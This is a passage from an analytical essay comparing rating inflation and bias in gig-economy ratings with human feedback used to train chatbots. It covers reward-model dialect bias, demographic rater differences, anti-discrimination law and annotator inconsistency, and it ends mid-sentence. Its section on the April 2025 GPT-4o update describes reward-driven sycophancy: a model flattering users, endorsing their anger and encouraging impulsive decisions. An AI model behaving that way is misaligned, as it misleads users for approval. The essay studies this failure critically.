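bits of information. With 33% of jobs at five stars, that is 0.91 bits. With 85% it is 0.61, and with 99% only 0.08.

Entropy measures how much a rating could reveal, but some of that is noise. Filippas and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between freelancers. The unexplained share grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This calculation assumes that freelancers' abilities stayed equally spread out. It could also be distorted if freelancers came to do more jobs per quarter, because a freelancer's average fits two ratings more closely than twenty. The researchers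 report that changing the minimum number of jobs made little difference.

When ratings are crowded together, a small bias also does more harm, because a slightly lower rating drops a worker below many others, as it did among the restaurant servers. Inflation can therefore increase the effect of prejudice on a worker's rank even if customers become no more prejudiced.

### Wine ratings inflate too

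If people inflate ratings to avoid harming a worker, they should have little reason to do so for a product. Filippas and colleagues predicted that product ratings would not inflate, and pointed to film reviews and similar ratings, which are lower and more spread out. Janssen and Ribar (2025) tested a product directly in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, using about 5.45 million English-language reviews from Vivino, an app on which people rate wines and keep tasting notes. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating a model predicted from the review text stayed at about 3.76.

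Ratings from reviewers with many followers rose by 0.20 stars, compared with 0.15 for everyone else, although Janssen and Ribar had expected those reviewers to inflate less because they have a reputation to protect. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of how reviewers change over time, reports that reviewers are less likely to inflate their ratings before they have been socialised into a platform's community. So belonging to a community may push ratings up even when no worker's income is at stake.

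A flaw in the wine data could explain part of the rise in ratings. The data include at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so a review from 2014 appears only if the wine received fewer than 100 reviews after it. The early reviews therefore come disproportionately from less popular wines. Janssen and Ribar cite a study that found higher ratings for more popular wines on Vivino, so the average rating could have risen as the mix of wines changed, even if no reviewer became more lenient. The wine study therefore weakens the claim that only ratings of people inflate but does not refute it.

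### Comparisons cannot inflate, but thumbs can

Most RLHF data are comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers and gives no score that could drift upwards. A lenient rater and a harsh one who agree on which answer is better produce the same label. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so equal extra leniency towards both cancels out. Comparisons also can't cluster at the top of a scale, because each one marks one answer as better and the other as worse.

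Comparisons can still become uninformative if every new model is compared with the same old one. Raters will eventually prefer a new model 99% of the time, and they may prefer the next one just as often. The developer then has trouble telling the two new models apart, as an employer does with two five-star freelancers. The developer can fix this by comparing new models with a stronger one, but if a marketplace added a sixth star, ratings would start inflating again.

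Ratings of single answers, which Metz and colleagues class as evaluative feedback, do depend on the rater's standards. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up with probability

$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - t)}}$$

where $r$ is the quality of the answer as the user sees it and $t$ is the user's standard. If $r$ is one point above $t$, the probability is 73%. If the standard then drops by half a point, it rises to 82%, exactly as it would if the answer had improved by half a point. The thumbs alone cannot show which of these happened.

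The harm from inflated ratings depends on how the developer uses them. If all the ratings come from the same week and users are equally lenient towards every answer, the better answers still score higher. But if a developer combines ratings from two years and users were more lenient in the second, the reward model will reward whatever distinguishes the second year's answers, perhaps a new style of formatting. A company that tracks its thumbs-up rate to see whether its chatbot is improving can also mistake growing leniency for better answers.

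The drift could also go the other way. People who get used to better chatbots may become harder to please, and then the thumbs-up rate would stay flat or fall while answers improved.

### Would anyone spare a chatbot's feelings?

The main cause of inflation in the labour market is weak in AI training. A paid annotator who picks answer B over answer A does not reduce a worker's income, so $c_i$ is close to zero, and by the formula any benefit from honesty is enough to make the annotator honest. That benefit may also be small, because an annotator in a hurry gains little from reading both answers closely. The resulting careless labels add noise or favour whatever looks good at a glance, but they do not make every answer look better.

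Chatbot users may be slightly more inclined to rate kindly. Filippas and colleagues describe a study of a travel website where fewer people left bad reviews after hotels began replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. They suggest that the replies embarrassed reviewers or reminded them that a real person would be hurt. A chatbot replies to everything, usually in a friendly tone, and some people who treat it as a companion might hesitate to press thumbs down. But no one's job depends on the click, and other users never see it. In these respects a thumbs down is closest to the labour market's private ratings before March 2015, which were candid.

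### Earning good ratings without being better

The rated party can also make ratings less informative. *Harvesting Ratings* is an economic model of sellers who use low prices to collect good reviews. In the model, a new seller of unknown quality competes with an established one. Buyers leave a positive rating if the value they got exceeds the price they paid by enough to justify the effort of rating. Later buyers see the rating but not the earlier price.

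A service worth $50 to the buyer and sold for $40 leaves the buyer $10 better off, and so does a service worth $20 and sold for $10. Suppose buyers leave a positive rating only when this gain exceeds the effort of rating, and the value they place on that effort is spread evenly from $0 to $40. A quarter of each service's buyers will then leave a positive rating, and later buyers cannot tell from the ratings which service is better. A seller with a poor service can therefore charge little at first, collect good ratings, and then raise the price.

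Good ratings then mean less, so buyers become reluctant to try even newcomers who have one. This can keep good sellers out of the market as well as bad ones. Making ratings easier to leave can worsen the problem. If the greatest effort of leaving a rating in the example were worth $20 instead of $40, half of the buyers would leave a positive rating, so a discount would buy twice as many. *Harvesting Ratings* therefore predicts that one-click systems, such as Amazon's, bring in more ratings but that each rating reveals less.

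The evidence for that prediction is weaker than the theory behind it. *Harvesting Ratings* cites an eBay experiment by Cabral and Li in which paying buyers $1 to leave a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. Buyers' gratitude for the dollar could explain the drop, even if sellers behaved no differently.

Agreement and flattery can inflate AI feedback the way a discount can inflate customer ratings. A user who asks for comments on a weak business plan may press thumbs up because the chatbot praised it. Training then makes praise more likely, including for the next weak plan. This requires no intent to flatter, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever behavior earned the reward.

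The problem is worse for AI in two ways. First, a seller who cuts prices to get better ratings loses income, which limits how long the strategy stays profitable, while a policy loses no reward by complimenting users unless another part of the reward penalises it. Second, buyers in the economic model know the true quality by the time they rate, so only later buyers are misled. A chatbot user may never find out that the plan was weak, so their rating may not reflect even their own interests.

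Having raters compare two answers, instead of giving each a thumbs up or down, protects against lenient raters but not against raters who favor flattery. If raters tend to prefer the more flattering answer, that answer will usually win the comparison, and the reward model will learn to score flattery highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

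The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That explanation fits ratings harvesting much better than reputation inflation. The model changed in a direction that users reward, and OpenAI did not report that users had become more lenient or felt sorry for the model. It is less certain how much of the change came from the thumbs feedback, because OpenAI had altered several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and did not publish a test of each change separately. OpenAI had the data and called the thumbs feedback a likely contributor, but that is an informed judgement.

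Research on marketplaces helps explain why OpenAI's checks before the release failed. Filippas and colleagues could detect inflation only because they had a second measure of satisfaction without the faults of the first. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but such a test has the same weakness as a reward based on what users like. Its release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The closest it had to an independent measure was a group of expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

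## What does demographic bias look like when the thing rated is a model's answer?

A chatbot has no race or gender, so raters can show demographic bias against it only if something in the text suggests a group of people. Even without such a cue, two groups of annotators can disagree about any answer.

### How demographic cues reach a reward model

A reward model scores a question and an answer together, so a demographic cue can come from either. A user may write in African American English, give a name, or mention being a 70-year-old woman. Some chatbots also store such facts and add them to later prompts. The answer may contain dialect, imitate a persona the user asked for, or describe people, as when one of two otherwise identical job references describes a man and the other a woman.

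A demographic cue in a question affects training only if it changes how answers to that question compare. Suppose a reward model gives a brisk list of steps 2.0 and a warm, reassuring answer 1.5 when the user is a man. If both scores are 0.4 lower when the user is a woman, the list still scores 0.5 higher, and the policy learns to favor it for both. But if the list gets 1.1 and the warm answer 1.6 when the user is a woman, the policy learns to give the list to men and the warm answer to women.

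Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem with a similar example in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They also tested a reward model from the company Skywork and found that it scored the same answer higher when the question mentioned a white or male person. A fixed bonus would cancel out in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. But the bonus was larger for answers that the policy had originally written for white or male users, so it varied between answers and could change which one scored highest.

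Researchers have also put the cue in the answer. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. Demir and colleagues report that such statements change which answers reward models favour. The test isolates the cue well, but chatbots rarely introduce themselves by gender, and the researchers acknowledge that real RLHF data does not look like this. So although the test provides good evidence that reward models can react to identity, it is a poor guide to how often they do so in practice.

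### Reward models and African American English

Dialect is a more realistic cue, because many people write in one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They started from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer, and removed anything containing code, leaving 1,843 examples. They then used rules to convert the text from standard English. Some change grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and others change spelling to match pronunciation.

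All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the conversion to African American English. Their accuracy on the original text ranged from 70% to 89%, and it fell by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English, but scored "1234" above the refusal in African American English.

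Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects, and every reward model scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. In a third test, they kept the question in African American English and changed only the dialect of the answer. Every model again scored the standard answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This test is the most relevant to RLHF, because RLHF also scores different answers to the same question. A policy trained on these scores would learn to reply in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

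The conversion rules are the main weakness of these results. They turned "the owner of the device" into "deh owner of deh device" and "lift each other up" into "lift eat otha up", which look more like typing errors than dialect. Speakers of African American English had approved the grammar rules, but reviewers rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A dialect classifier gave the converted answers an average score of 0.10 for African American English, compared with 0.39 for text written by speakers. The reward models may therefore have been penalising strange spelling. The PIN example fits this explanation, because the rules garbled the refusal but left "1234" unchanged.

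Results on human writing are much less consistent. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 texts in African American English, mostly tweets, against versions people had rewritten in standard English. Six reward models favoured the standard version, nine favoured the original, and two showed no significant difference. But the tweets were not answers to a question, so the researchers had to leave the question blank, and it is unclear what a reward model's score means without one. Together, the two datasets are good evidence that reward models handle unfamiliar English badly, but weaker evidence that they penalise African American English as such.

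Replying in standard English is also not obviously a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy can't be defended this way, because users should not get worse answers for leaving out the word "is".

### A gap that changes direction

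Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard and African American English. Only the dialect of the problem changed, and the correct answer stayed the same. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, with five scoring the answer higher after the standard version and three after the African American English version.

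The direction also varied by task. Across the ten models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher on average when the problem was in standard English. The gap was 0.04 for maths, which was not significant, and it reversed for logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14). All these gaps are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The reward models use different scales, so those with widely spread scores have the most influence on these averages.

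On the home-services platform, by contrast, the average gap under the five-star system consistently favoured White workers. A company that knew the size of that penalty could in principle add it back to the average. A gap that changes direction is harder to correct, because an adjustment based on algorithm problems would make the gap on planning problems worse. It is also easier to miss, since Yang's four task gaps average only about 0.06, and an auditor who looked at the overall figure might conclude there was almost no problem.

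Yang found another reversal between two reward models from the research institute Ai2. The one built on the base version of Meta's Llama 8B favoured standard English by 0.41 points, while the one built on the version Meta had further trained to follow instructions favoured African American English by 0.19. The two models use different scales, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference in size between the gaps. Calculated from Yang's test statistics, the gaps are roughly 0.35 and 0.31 standard deviations, which makes them about equally large.

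These gaps may matter less for training than they seem to. Yang compared scores across two versions of a question, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences between answers to the same question. The labels would not correct a constant offset in favour of one dialect, so the offset could easily differ between tasks and models. The offset would do harm if a developer compared scores across questions, for example to pick the highest-scoring conversations for further training. For ordinary RLHF, the accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* is better evidence of a problem, because it measures whether the reward model still ranks two answers to the same question correctly.

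Yang also used the reward models to score single words and word fragments as replies to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts. This means the reward models do not simply penalise dialect vocabulary, but neither "wanna" nor "Calculate" is a sensible reply to that question, so it is hard to know what the scores measure.

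### Why the bias may come from pretraining

Uber computes a driver's average only from riders' ratings, but developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. The reward model can therefore have a bias that no rater expressed.

This explanation is plausible for dialect. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public preference datasets behind 13 of the 17 reward models, and the average score for African American English was only 0.05 to 0.08. Annotators therefore had little chance to mark the dialect down. A reward model scoring text in that dialect has few relevant labels to go on and must rely more on what the language model learned earlier.

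Yang shows that language models treat African American English and standard English differently even before annotators are involved. Nine base models, which had been through pretraining but no training on human preferences, all predicted African American English less accurately. The average gap in prediction loss was 0.56 nats per token (a word or part of one), which is equivalent to giving each token about 57% of the probability it would have had in standard English. However, text to which a model assigns a low probability will not necessarily get a low reward.

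*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence, this time about values. It compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma and traces differences in their values to the original language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. Raters cannot explain a difference between two reward models trained on the same labels, though they could still have added a bias that both models share.

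That experiment did not test dialect, and Yang did not train any models, so neither study shows where dialect bias comes from. If pretraining is a major source, fairer annotators would remove the bias only if they also labelled enough text in the dialect to override what the model had already learned.

### When groups of people judge the same answers

Researchers can measure differences between raters directly by asking raters who they are. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. They said how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped, and helpful, which produced 27,375 ratings.

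Ali and colleagues then estimated how ratings varied by gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, controlling for the others in each case. They report, for example, that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did. The table converts all the significant gaps in the same way.

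| Raters | Compared with | Judgement | Odds ratio | Share who agree, if 40% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
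| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The researchers tested 70 gaps and found these seven to be significant, where we would expect three or four by chance alone. Most of the seven are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two gaps between conservatives and liberals are the least certain.

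Even the best-supported differences between demographic groups are a poor guide to how an individual will rate an answer. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was only 0.38 among women, the same among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups the researchers examined. Two women often disagreed about the same answer, so the average difference between women and men is small compared with the variation within each group.

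The questions and answers were also unusual. All the questions concerned gender, and many came from collections of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Men and women, or liberals and conservatives, seem more likely to disagree about such answers than about a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. These gaps are therefore a poor guide to the average chatbot conversation, though they may be a reasonable guide to contentious ones.

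### What a model learns from one group's ratings

In their first experiment, Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences carry over to the trained model. They trained with direct preference optimisation and used the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated the training with seven language models and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, grade the results.

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 points lower on a 100-point toxicity scale than answers from models trained on men's ratings. The grader judged answers emotionally aware 4.9 percentage points more often when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 4.6 points more often when they were trained on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

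The researchers found no significant differences between the groups on the dimension they had not trained, though small ones could have gone undetected. For instance, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not noticeably change emotional awareness. This does not mean the two dimensions are independent, since in a later experiment in the same study, training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points compared with no training.

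Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. This may be because strict raters give more useful labels. Someone who agrees that nearly every answer is emotionally aware provides little information about which ones are best, just like an employer who gives everyone five stars. Similarly, in research on shop customers, people from underrepresented groups rated poor service less harshly than white people did.

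The grader could also be responsible for the differences between groups. If GPT-4o-mini grades emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White liberals, a model that learned exactly what Black participants value would still get a lower grade. The researchers checked the grader against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which suggests it is generally competent. But the groups differ by only three to five points, so a slight bias in the other 15% of cases could produce the differences. So although the experiment is good evidence that models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently, it only weakly supports the claim that one group's ratings make a better model.

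The sample was also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The result was similar across all seven language models, but all seven were trained on the same ratings, so any fluke in those ratings would have affected all of them. A stronger design would also divide raters into two groups at random, train a model on each group's ratings, and measure how much the results differed. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of a five-point difference comes from demographics and how much from which people happened to take part.

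### Do other datasets show the same differences?

A much larger study found that age divides raters more than ethnicity or politics does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two anonymous models at once, drawn from 28, and choose the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it dropped from second to tenth.

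These shifts overstate how much people disagree. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in score could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked for help with code and older people asked about their health, the two groups could rank the models differently even if their tastes were identical. Ali and colleagues avoided this by having everyone rate answers from the same pool. The larger study's advantage is that its conversations resemble ordinary use. The researchers who ran it work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

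Some tasks show no gap between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on what to do in a range of everyday situations. Each group chose the actions that expressed a given trait about equally often. Equal averages can hide disagreement, since two groups could each choose such an action half the time but in different situations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every demographic group has its own preferences. How much raters differ seems to depend heavily on what they are judging.

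### The missing test of annotators

The main studies of customer ratings measured bias against the people being rated and controlled for differences between customers, as the restaurant study did by relying on the seating rota. The research on people who rate AI answers compares groups of raters. Women and men may rate an answer's toxicity differently without either group reacting to a demographic cue in it, so these findings neither confirm nor contradict the five-star gap.

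The dialect studies come closer, since they vary a cue and keep the meaning the same, but they test reward models rather than people. The nearest evidence about people comes from content moderation. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work by Sap and others, who found racial bias in toxicity labels, with annotators more likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. But those annotators were judging whether other people's tweets were offensive, and annotators might react differently when choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers.

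A direct test would show annotators pairs of answers and randomly vary which one contained the dialect or the name. Suppose annotators were as biased as the home-services customers appeared to be, and the cue lowered an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 46.5%. About 1,600 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars per label, they would cost $1,600 to $16,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

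Researchers would then need to train two reward models from the same language model, one on labels from pairs with the cue and the other on labels from the same pairs without it. Any bias in both models would probably come from pretraining, while a difference between them would suggest that the annotators introduced it. None of the studies above makes this comparison. Outside researchers cannot reconstruct it from existing data either, because most public preference datasets include little or no information about who the annotators were.

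## When is a difference between raters an error, and when is it a legitimate view?

Whether a rating is biased depends on what it should measure. Suppose a rider gives a White driver five stars and a Black driver four for equally good driving, because the rider felt less at ease with the Black driver. The four is a mistake if ratings should measure the quality of the driving, but accurate if they should measure how much the rider enjoyed the trip. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that Uber's ratings are subjective by design, so calling a prejudiced rating an error "overstates the case".

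The rider reported their dissatisfaction accurately, so the objection to the four stars has to be that a company should not punish a worker for this kind of dissatisfaction.

### Customers' prejudice in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, already applies this principle when an employer openly acts on customers' prejudice. Noah Zatz, a law professor at UCLA, gives the example of a taxi company that hires more White drivers because passengers prefer them. That is intentional discrimination, even if the company only wants to please its customers. Zatz argues that a passenger vote on which drivers to keep "launders" the company's intent. Drivers still lose their jobs because of passengers' prejudice, but the company never considers anyone's race.

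Workers can sue under Title VII in two ways. In a disparate treatment claim, they argue that the employer treated them worse because of a trait such as race. In a disparate impact claim, they argue that a neutral rule harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. A disparate impact claim seems to suit ratings better, but Rosenblat and colleagues expected it to fail for three reasons. Title VII protects employees, and Uber classifies its drivers as independent contractors. An employer can defend a harmful rule as a business necessity, and Uber could say that it has no affordable substitute for riders' ratings. Drivers also don't have the data to prove the harm.

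Cunningham-Parmeter (2023), in *Discrimination by Algorithm*, agrees that the business necessity defence is a serious obstacle and relies on disparate treatment instead. On this argument, a company's liability depends on how much power it gives its customers. If a worker automatically loses the job because of a low average rating, customers are "action managers", and the company should be liable for their prejudice just as it is for a supervisor's. If a manager reads the ratings and then decides, customers are "advisory clients", and the company should be liable only if biased ratings helped motivate the decision.

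This works best against a customer who gives every woman one star. But Uber averages ratings over 500 trips, so changing one rating from five stars to one lowers the average by only 0.008. A driver is more likely to lose their account because many riders each occasionally took off a star, and few of them could be shown to have discriminated on purpose. A disparate impact claim would cover this diffuse bias because it doesn't require intent, but the company could then raise the business necessity defence again.

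European law gives employers less room to blame their customers. Ducato, Kullmann and Rocca (2019), in *Five stars wars*, discuss two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In one, a company said it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes, and the court called this direct discrimination. In the other, a customer had asked for "no veil next time", and the court held that a customer's wishes could not justify discrimination. Ducato and colleagues conclude that an employer is responsible for the bias in ratings it uses, and that the law should treat ratings as a suspect basis for employment decisions. The analogy between these cases and ratings is reasonable, but the prejudice in both cases was explicit, while a four-star rating comes with no explanation. European workers may also struggle to get the ratings data.

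The main American test case has so far failed for lack of evidence. Thomas Liu, a former Uber driver, sued in October 2020, arguing that Uber knew passengers were prone to discriminate and used their ratings anyway (Eidelson, 2020, *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings*). Bloomberg Law's *Uber Wins Dismissal of Star-Rating Racial Bias Claims, For Now* (2021) reports that a federal judge dismissed the complaint as "sparse and poorly drafted" but could easily imagine a similar claim succeeding. Liu's lawyers then submitted a survey of 20,000 drivers, but the judge still found too little to suggest a racial disparity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Again Wins Race Bias Class Action Dismissal in California* (2022).

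A federal appeals court agreed in June 2024, according to *9th Circ. Won't Revive Ex-Uber Driver's Bias Suit* (Eslinger, 2024). The following month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2024), which enforces Title VII, told the court that it had demanded too much of Liu at such an early stage. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Driver Gets New EEOC Boost in Customer-Ratings Bias Appeal* (2024) describes the filing as support for a rehearing by the full court. By then the case had run for almost four years, and no court had examined whether Uber's ratings were biased. Rosenblat and colleagues had predicted the problem in 2016: a driver needs Uber's data to show a disparity, but has to make a disparity plausible before a court will order Uber to hand over its data.

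### What are annotators for?

In the employment case, nearly everyone agrees that a rider's preference about race should not count. It is much less clear which of an annotator's preferences should count when a developer trains a chatbot. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on why the developer consults annotators, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

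Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they favored applicants who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

Annotators may instead provide *evidence* about something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community believes or prefers. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

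Finally, annotators may have *authority* to decide what the model should do, like a small legislature. Their decision then counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it is wrong. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this authority, but thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could if the company has agreed to be bound by its decision.

### One joke, three ways to use the ratings

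Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke for a wedding speech, and the joke makes fun of the accent of the groom's immigrant parents. A hundred raters say whether they find it offensive. Eighty of them come from families with no recent history of immigration, and 20 of these 80 object. The other 20 raters are immigrants or the children of immigrants, and 15 of them object. In total, 35 of the 100 raters find the joke offensive.

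If annotators extend the designers' judgement, these numbers hardly matter. Suppose the company's policy allows teasing about a user's own family. The raters should then be people who understand that policy, and they should judge whether the joke complies with it. The 35 objectors have misapplied the policy, so the company can overrule them, explain the policy again, or replace them. Recruiting more immigrants to make the raters more representative would make sense only if the new raters were better at applying the policy.

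If the company is using raters as evidence about a fact, such as whether jokes like this make immigrants feel unwelcome at a wedding, it should ask the people who are likely to know. The 20 raters from immigrant families are better placed to answer than the other 80, so the company should recruit more people like them and give their answers more weight. When raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. If most of the well-informed raters agree, the company has reason to trust them and can reasonably use a single yes-or-no label.

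If annotators provide evidence about a community's views, disagreement is part of what the company wants to find out. The label should be a percentage, and the pool of raters should match the community. If a tenth of the community comes from immigrant families, the estimate is $0.9 \times 25\% + 0.1 \times 75\% = 30\%$. If half of it does, the estimate is 50%. The same hundred answers can therefore mean that most people accept the joke or that people are evenly divided, depending on which community the company chooses, and the ratings can't determine that choice.

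If annotators have authority, the company should draw them at random from the public and ask whether the chatbot *should* tell such jokes. This differs from asking whether the jokes are offensive, since someone can find a joke offensive and still want the chatbot to tell it. If they voted 65 to 35 in favour, the company would have to allow the jokes even if its designers disliked them. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, especially when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote may win another. But people from immigrant families could lose every vote on jokes about immigrants, so a developer who gives annotators authority also has to decide how much to protect minorities.

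Coyne recommends using different models for different qualities: extension for style, evidence about preferences for offensiveness, evidence about facts for accuracy, and authority for politically controversial questions. This is more sensible than having one pool of annotators judge everything, but someone still has to decide whether the joke's style or its offensiveness matters more. Coyne acknowledges this, and suggests asking whether designers, evidence or the public should settle such conflicts too.

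### Why a developer's purpose has to match its methods

A developer that leaves its purpose unclear gets labels that are hard to interpret. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that an annotator could take this to mean by the company's standards, the community's or their own. Annotators who choose different standards will disagree even if they have the same values, which may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

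A company can also claim one purpose and follow another. Suppose it removes every annotator who disagrees with its staff, then says that the public decided how its chatbot handles jokes. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the company keeps control while appearing to give it up. Zatz makes nearly the same complaint about customer ratings. In both cases, the company chooses whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers, so it should be responsible for the result.

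Evidence about preferences has the same problem as the rider's four stars. Suppose a representative sample of the public likes an answer less when it is in African American English. The developer has measured the public's preferences correctly, so if the preference comes from prejudice, the developer needs a reason other than measurement error to disregard it. Title VII gives employers such a reason. Coyne's authority model allows limits on annotators' discretion, but the designers or the law would have to set them.

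### Ratings that express no preference

All of this assumes that annotators have a view to report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. The paper draws on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories. They applied these categories to 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, the same person had rated exactly the same question and answer more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

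| Category | What the annotator does | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having any preference | Scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
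| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | Scores an answer that merely repeats the question 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may not be firm | Scores an answer that agrees with a political statement 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Researchers have proposed several tests to tell errors from legitimate views. An annotator who scores the same item very differently on another day may have no real opinion about it. One whose score changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't has probably formed a preference on the spot. If swapping the order of two answers changes the choice, the annotator may be picking whichever comes first. A developer can also check whether someone's ratings of related items are consistent with each other.

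The table does not show how common each category is, because it leaves out everyone who answered consistently. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from how they defined the category.

The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". But the first request scored 15 points higher on average, so the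 raters as a group seem to have seen a difference that the researchers did not. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be a reasonable response to the wording.

A rater can also be consistent without holding a legitimate view. Someone who always marks down African American English will pass all of these tests, and so will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

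### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures need some explanation, because the filter did not use any of the tests above. It grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

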